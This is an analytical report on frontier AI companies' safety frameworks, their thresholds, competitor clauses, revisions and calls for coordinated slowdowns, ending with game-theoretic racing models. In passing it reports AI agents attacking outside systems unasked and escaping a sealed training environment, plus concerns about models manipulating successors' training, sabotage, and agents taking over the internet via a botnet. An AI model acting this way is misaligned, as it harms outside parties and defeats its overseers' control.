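# Innovation and safeguards in frontier AI companies: what safety pledges claim and what the evidence shows

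## What safety frameworks are and what it means for them to slow a company

A frontier AI company builds frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known companies. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI with advisers from more than 30 countries.

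Since 2023, many frontier AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for testing their models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and for acting on the results. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but laws in California and the EU now partly overlap with them. Companies often present their frameworks as an aid to innovation. Critics respond that the frameworks slow companies down, or that companies loosen them as soon as they would cause delays. This dispute is hard to settle partly because "slow" has several meanings, and a company can be slow in one sense and quick in others.

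### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more training before it is very useful to customers.

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model receives rewards for good results on tasks. Sometimes people rate the model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers instead. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from work after pretraining, so a company that pauses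 RL may give up real progress even if it never interrupts a pretraining run.

The company then builds the model into a system, with a chat window or a programming interface, access to the web, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Its own staff often use this system before anyone else does, which is called internal deployment. This matters for speed because a company whose new model already helps write the code for the next one gets much of the model's value before the first customer sees it. The company also takes on risk early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the possibility that AI systems widely used inside an AI company could manipulate how their successors are trained. Finally, the company releases the model to outside customers, watches how people use it, and updates it.

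Safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the risk from a model, can act at any of these points. A 2025 update to the same *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by stage. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data or teach the model to refuse, add filters to the product, and monitor use after release. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safeguards in a similar way, with sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale after public release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL training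 run.

### How a framework works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies above, describes the core of a framework as an "if-then" structure. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before continuing.

To write the "if", a company first works out, step by step, how a model might contribute to a disaster and which abilities it would need. The company uses this to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for each kind of risk, High and Critical. For example, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

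Testing comes next, usually before release and often during training as well. The testers have to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. If the model crosses the threshold, the company strengthens its security to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and adds measures against misuse by customers. It then judges whether the risk that remains with those safeguards working is low enough to release the model or train it further, which the Forum treats as a separate threshold.

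The company itself makes that decision, usually through executives who are also responsible for its commercial results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

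OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra. On 7 August, it announced that after internal tests it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened security, monitored every use in which Astra acted on its own with tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (*Safety overview*, 2026). Even the highest threshold therefore set conditions for release rather than prohibiting it.

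Frameworks differ in how firmly they provide for halting a release or development. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contained safeguards for release. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. The Canadian developer Cohere set neither, so a company can have a framework without a written rule for when it would stop.

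### The three main frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the earliest of the three, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The original version set required protections for different levels of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. The company has since rewritten the policy. The July 2026 version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research. It also commits Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards.

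OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and issued a second version in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Because of the Critical-level rule, the August 2026 finding affected Astra's development as well as its launch. OpenAI keeps a separate document on its legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

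Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists versions of the framework from 17 May 2024 to April 2026 (version 3.1). The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each. The levels cover deliberate misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions.

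The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 spread the practice beyond these firms. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, agreeing to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies: the three above and those from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published the framework they promised.

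### Four meanings of "slower"

The most familiar meaning of slowing a company is a later release date. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because the public sees when a model came out but not when it would have come out without the safeguards. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the model. Astra came out on 3 September, but outsiders could not tell how many days the safeguards had added because they did not know when OpenAI would otherwise have released it.

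A safeguard can also make a model more expensive to run. Monitors, for example, are AI systems that need chips of their own. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its research used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varied widely between tasks. People outside the company may not notice the added expense, which shows up as higher prices, lower profit margins, or experiments that the company no longer has the chips to run.

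A company may also limit access to a model. It may give the model, or its strongest features, only to selected users (a restricted release), or release it to everyone with safeguards that sometimes block harmless requests (over-refusal). OpenAI did some of both with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features, and that OpenAI had warned of safeguards mistakenly flagging legitimate work. Security staff probably lose the most from these limits, because their legitimate work looks a lot like an attack.

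Finally, a safeguard can slow progress towards the next model. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This kind of delay is the closest to what people usually mean by slowing innovation, but it is also the hardest to measure from outside because companies keep the schedule of their next model secret.

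One of these effects can cause another. Chips that run monitors cannot run experiments, and a product that comes out late brings in money late. But one effect can also occur without any of the others. Suppose an imaginary company, Larkspur, plans to release a model on 1 March. In January its tests show that the model has crossed the threshold for cybersecurity. Larkspur already vets some of its customers, so it gives 200 vetted security firms access to the tools for writing attack code and keeps them off for everybody else. The model still comes out on 1 March and costs the same to run, and Larkspur's engineers keep the full version for their work on the next model. The safeguard affects only access, but it greatly restricts what an honest security consultant who is not on the list can do with the model.

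If Larkspur had instead stopped all its research runs for three weeks while it sealed off its test machines, the next model would have arrived three weeks late. Customers would still have got the finished model on 1 March with every feature, because it needed no more research. Anyone who compared release dates would find no slowdown in either case. Release dates can just as easily overstate a slowdown. A company that holds back a release for a month but lets its own engineers use the model in the meantime may lose little or no time on the next one.

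### Two claims and what they predict

Google DeepMind claims in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that the policy "enables Google's AI innovation and deployment". One argument for this is that safeguards protect demand. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back adoption. Another argument is that safeguards can prevent accidents that would stop a laboratory's work altogether. After a security incident in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then had to review the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Stronger isolation beforehand might have disrupted its work less.

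The opposing claim, that safeguards constrain innovation, also has support from the companies. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Bengio and colleagues wrote in their 2025 update that strong coding ability is useful to both honest programmers and attackers, so a developer that limits it gives up something customers want. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a company that holds itself to a fixed standard of risk could handicap its own development if others proceed with weaker safeguards, but that if it measures itself against its rivals instead, the accepted level of risk may creep upwards for everyone.

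Both claims are loose as slogans, but each implies things that somebody could check.

| What to look at | If safeguards enable innovation | If safeguards constrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Companies with safeguards ready in advance release sooner after crossing a threshold | Stricter companies release later than rivals with similar models |
| Running cost | Overhead falls with practice, or customers pay for the assurance | Overhead stays high and cuts into margins or research |
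| Access | Safeguards open up uses the company would otherwise withhold, and cautious buyers choose the safer product | Users meet refusals and move to a rival |
| Next model | Safeguards prevent incidents that would have stopped research for longer | Pauses and security work cost more research time than they save |

A safeguard can slow a company at first and still help it later. A monitor that uses a fifth as much computing power as the system it monitors is a burden this year, but could be a net benefit if it prevents a month-long shutdown next year. Comparisons between companies can also easily mislead. The company with the most capable model tends to cross the safety thresholds first, so it will often have both the heaviest safeguards and the strongest sales, even if neither caused the other.

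Critics also charge that companies loosen rules just as they start to bind, which makes the evidence even harder to interpret. Outsiders would then see prompt releases and little burden from safeguards, much as they would if the safeguards were helpful and easy to meet. The timing and direction of changes can help distinguish these cases. If the critics are right, companies should tend to weaken a requirement shortly before a model would trigger it, especially when a rival is close behind. A company whose safeguards help it more than they burden it should have little reason to change the rule at that point.

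## What the companies' own documents say

A company's documents are poor evidence that its safeguards help it innovate, because the company decides what goes into them and benefits from sounding responsible. But they show which arguments the company relies on and what it is willing to promise. They are most informative when the company changes a promise and has to explain why. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so its promises can be compared over time.

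### Why companies think safeguards help

The earliest argument is about incentives inside the company. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could train and launch more capable models only once it had the matching safeguards, so a team that wanted a bigger model had its own reason to care whether those safeguards worked. In a February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic called this an "internal forcing function" and judged it a success. To meet its ASL-3 standard (the third of its "AI Safety Levels", or tiers of safeguards), the company built better classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and described the burden on its operations as reasonable.

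This is decent evidence that a rule can get safeguards built, but weaker evidence that the rule helped Anthropic innovate, because a company only needs to force itself to do things it would otherwise put off. A threshold can also create an incentive to avoid safeguards. Crossing one could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed. According to GovAI, this incentive was one of the justifications for the 2026 rewrite of the policy.

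Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader argument, called the "race to the top", that one company's good safety practice pushes its rivals to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

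The mechanism is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and a laboratory that loses several of them for the same reason learns what would have kept them. But the evidence is Amodei's own experience, and Anthropic benefits if people believe him. The pressure should also work best for practices that candidates can see and that would hurt a rival less than losing staff. These probably include a filter for questions about pathogens but not a six-month pause. Amodei also acknowledges that the leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

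Some public evidence supports the claim that safety practices spread through imitation. OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after Anthropic's. Anthropic also says that some companies have deployed similar classifiers for biological weapons, and that the ideas behind these voluntary policies informed laws in California, New York and the EU. Whether the practices constrain the companies that adopt them depends on each company's wording.

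OpenAI puts more weight on trust. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a technical lead will matter little if people, institutions and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it. Lehane writes that strong safeguards "are not a concession against innovation" but part of the infrastructure for widespread adoption. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* similarly describes safety as the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones. If safety is defined this way, no delay could count as evidence that safeguards hinder innovation, so the definition does little to show whether they do.

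Lehane's argument about trust is more substantial, but it mostly supports rules for everyone. If one company's model causes a disaster, customers may well lose trust in all AI models, including those of a company that spent heavily on prevention. A careful company then pays the full cost of its safeguards but shares the benefit with its rivals. Lehane concludes that the United States needs mandatory requirements for the handful of laboratories at the frontier. In the same essay, Lehane concedes that safeguards and speed can conflict, and says that if OpenAI cannot meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first.

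Companies also argue that they learn how to make AI safe by building and releasing it. OpenAI has long defended releasing models in steps, which it calls iterative deployment, on the grounds that real use exposes problems that laboratory tests miss. Lehane reasons similarly about research and wants OpenAI to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong.

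This argument can justify either speed or delay. It was a reason to keep building in 2023, and Amodei now uses it as a reason to slow down, since researchers finally have something useful to do with the time. It is also easier to defend for building models than for releasing them. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a bug bounty, in which the company pays outsiders who find ways around its filters. Anthropic set itself the goal of finding such weaknesses at least as well with its own methods. It built an automated system, compared the results with bounties run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic did learn from outsiders here, but a bounty needs only a few hundred participants, not a public release.

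### How the frameworks deal with rivals

Many safety frameworks mention competitors, which they would have little reason to do if safeguards mainly helped the company that adopted them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), examined the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk measured against competitors' models. Those six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

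A company must measure a new model's marginal risk against a baseline, such as a world without AI, the models of 2023, or its own previous model. Williams and colleagues consider these comparisons generally sensible, but they object to using a competitor's current model as the baseline, because the standard then falls whenever a competitor behaves badly. They note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

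The five companies other than Anthropic used these comparisons in different ways in their 2025 frameworks:

| Company and version | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The company may adjust its recommended level of security |
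| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches Meta's critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including models that anyone can download | The level of capability that Microsoft assigns to its model |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches Amazon's threshold |

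OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the comparison when they decide how strong their safeguards should be, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make it earlier, when they decide how dangerous the model is. Making it earlier may be more permissive. If a similar model is already available, Meta could conclude that its own model does not "uniquely enable" a disaster and so never reaches the threshold. It would then have no safeguard to lower and no change to announce. Williams and colleagues caution that Meta does not make clear how it applies the test, and that Amazon's "existing tools" may or may not include other AI models.

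Google DeepMind has also changed its wording. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, did not compare its models with competitors'. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a milder version, writing that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

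Some of these texts may soon be out of date. Google DeepMind has issued version 3.1 of its framework since the brief appeared, and Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first framework had no provision about competitors, but the April 2025 version added one. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

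The reasoning behind the clause is that if a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents little harm but still burdens honest users. Williams and colleagues argue that this holds only under fairly narrow conditions. Attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. These conditions may not hold, since an attacker might use the best-known model or combine two models with different strengths.

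The reasoning is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to that advice. The risk of losing control of an AI system can also increase with each additional system. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

OpenAI would also have to estimate another company's capabilities and safeguards from the outside, which is difficult because companies have trouble assessing even their own models. Williams and colleagues point out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for ASL-3. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret, which would make their protections look weaker than they are.

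Such errors could lower the safeguards of two companies that both mean well. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models. Alder's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and Birch's stop 90%. Both companies have a clause like OpenAI's, and each takes it as permission to drop to one percentage point above its rival. If both could measure perfectly, Alder would drop to 91% and the process would stop, because Birch would have no weaker rival.

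Suppose each company underestimates the other by three points because it cannot see all of the other's safeguards. Alder thinks Birch stops 87% of dangerous requests, so it lowers its own rate from 95% to 88%. Birch then thinks Alder stops 85% and drops from 90% to 86%. In the next round, Alder drops to 84% and Birch to 82%. Alder now lets through 16 dangerous requests in every hundred instead of 5, and Birch lets through 18 instead of 10. After each cut, the company that made it believes it is still the safer of the two.

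A careless third company could have the same effect even if everyone measured perfectly. If a new competitor with an equally capable model stopped only 40% of dangerous requests, Alder and Birch could both drop to 41%. OpenAI's requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but the company judges that itself, under commercial pressure. The duty to announce any change is probably the stronger protection, because outsiders would at least know about the change and could object.

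Williams and colleagues describe two ways safeguards can weaken. One company's defection can trigger a sudden race to the bottom, or many small steps, each defensible by itself, can add up without anyone noticing. They base this on the wording of the frameworks and give no example of a company using a clause in its framework to lower its safeguards.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Under its 2023 commitment to pause, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it made this exception much broader. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and press the US government to regulate. Well before the 2026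 rewrite, therefore, the commitment depended on what competitors did. GovAI notes that many readers still took it to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Some of the smaller revisions came at convenient times for the companies. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive tests from three months to six, and in the same update it admitted that its most recent tests had finished three days late. It said that the short interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of better methods. That explanation is reasonable, but the change also relaxed a deadline that Anthropic had just missed.

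On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it was activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued in its changelog that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. That may well be right, but a critic who expects companies to loosen rules shortly before they apply would have predicted this timing.

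In the same month, however, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model required them. A company that wanted to avoid the burden could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

Anthropic's documents from February 2026 are similarly mixed. Under the policy then in force, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had mitigated the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and the requirement. But Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, even though it did not think the policy required one.

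#### What version 3.0 removed and added

The rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026. Most importantly, it dropped the commitment to pause whenever Anthropic could not keep risks at an acceptable level. It also stopped specifying fixed tiers of safeguards for more advanced future models. Anthropic had previously planned to require security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. Version 3.0 made this a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do alone.

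Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and committed to maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. It also introduced risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the risk reports, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and must admit when a model poses a significant risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, says they are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress.

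Anthropic has since met several goals. By April 2026, it had launched its planned "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional ways to reach very high levels of security, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. The roadmap has also grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October edition included a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI research. A roadmap can keep safety work moving, but Anthropic faces only some embarrassment if it misses a target, whereas missing a requirement under the old policy was supposed to stop development.

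Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the government action Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt had been slow. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had described its top level of security as "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

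A collective action problem was behind all three. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen, but it changed the policy in anticipation.

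GovAI's analysts were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive on closer reading. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like the risk reports. They also noted that Anthropic would largely be evaluating itself.

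#### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic has made four further updates. After readers asked for clarification, version 3.1 in April stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.3 in May made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. The model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19 in its effects, whereas version 3.0 had required something far worse. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

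An appendix to that version sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
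- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will again delay as needed.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix leaves out the case in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the rewrite and described as likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic's firm promises to delay therefore apply where a delay would put it at the least disadvantage, either because no competitor is close enough to overtake it or because its competitors are also being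 careful.

Anthropic's default has also changed. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might often lead to the same decision if Anthropic had perfect information, but it expects that in many cases it will not know enough to tell which situation it is in. A company in doubt kept its safeguards up under the old approach but has no duty to delay under the new one.

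### From separate promises to shared rules

In 2026, the companies and their employees began to say openly that competition was limiting how careful they could be. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, employees of the leading AI companies urged the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatories, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, put the number at 1,134.

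The signatories wrote that no company could risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but both defect because each does better by defecting whatever the other does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the letter's wording. OpenAI was not a neutral party to its employees' appeal, but its involvement suggests that its management agreed with the signatories about competitive pressure.

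In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei's September essay reached a similar conclusion for two reasons. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

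Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to taking only the first on its own, giving outside evaluators access close to an employee's. The other two would directly limit the pace of progress, but they require other companies in democratic countries, and then authoritarian governments, to take part in setting common limits. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the US lead.

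Practical work on shared standards began around the same time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were considering a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described plans to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, set out a plan for compatible national and international standards.

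On 30 November, both companies went further. Amodei published principles for legislation in the second essay, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. No competitor had to match this costly step, so Anthropic does consider some delays possible to take alone. Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development as a whole, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

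On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before moving past each threshold.

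OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. A single number is easier for competitors to compare than the capability thresholds in existing frameworks, but it does not directly measure what a model can do or whether anyone can control it. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

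OpenAI argued that shared rules were necessary so that cautious companies would not fall behind. As an example, it cited its own decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent had escaped from a sealed-off training environment. As Constantin pointed out, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies were following the rules, or what would happen to one that broke them. If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, these omissions matter because each company would still gain by breaking an agreement that nobody enforced.

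### Whether the revisions refute the enabling claim

Critics can argue from this history that the companies' actions show they regard safeguards as a burden. If safeguards helped a company to innovate, it would want to keep them whatever its rivals did, and might even be glad if its rivals had none. Instead, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its safeguards, and both companies now say that they need everyone else to slow down too.

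The critics are largely right about the most demanding safeguards. Pausing alone, or building security that could withstand the best-resourced states, costs a company more than it gets back, and the companies have said as much. But when Anthropic revised its commitments, it kept the ASL-3 protections it had already built at reasonable cost and gave up promises about much more expensive ones. That fits a modest version of the enabling claim, in which only some safeguards pay for themselves. Williams and colleagues suggest they might do so because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for regulation and protect it after an incident.

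The usual reply to the critics is that if one company paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. This is a serious defence of the decision to revise the policy, but it depends on the pause slowing the company down, so it does not support the claim that strong safeguards help the company that adopts them.

The reply also assumes that competitors are less careful, that they would carry on regardless, and that a pause would change nobody's mind, all of which are hard to check. GovAI thought that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Nobody knows, because Anthropic never tested this under the old policy. Any company can also make the same argument about itself. Anthropic describes itself as a responsible developer that must not fall behind, and OpenAI wants to protect cautious laboratories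 from being left behind. If every company reasons this way, none of them will slow down, even those that sincerely want to.

The race to the top has this problem too, because companies that imitate each other's safeguards can also imitate each other's exceptions. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, and within the next six months OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks that included some comparison to other models or tools. The timing does not prove that they copied Anthropic, since all the companies were under similar pressure.

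Shared rules would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful alone, but also some of the advantage, because a company cannot recruit people or win customers with a practice that every competitor has to follow. The companies' case for safeguards would then rest less on beating rivals and more on keeping public trust and avoiding accidents that could stop the whole industry.

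## What formal models predict about safety and speed

Companies that say they cannot slow down alone are making a claim about incentives. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such claims, in which each company does whatever serves it best given what its rivals do. The modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own choice. The results depend on the assumptions, so it matters which assumptions fit the industry.

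### Racing to build the first powerful AI

Much of this work goes back to a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

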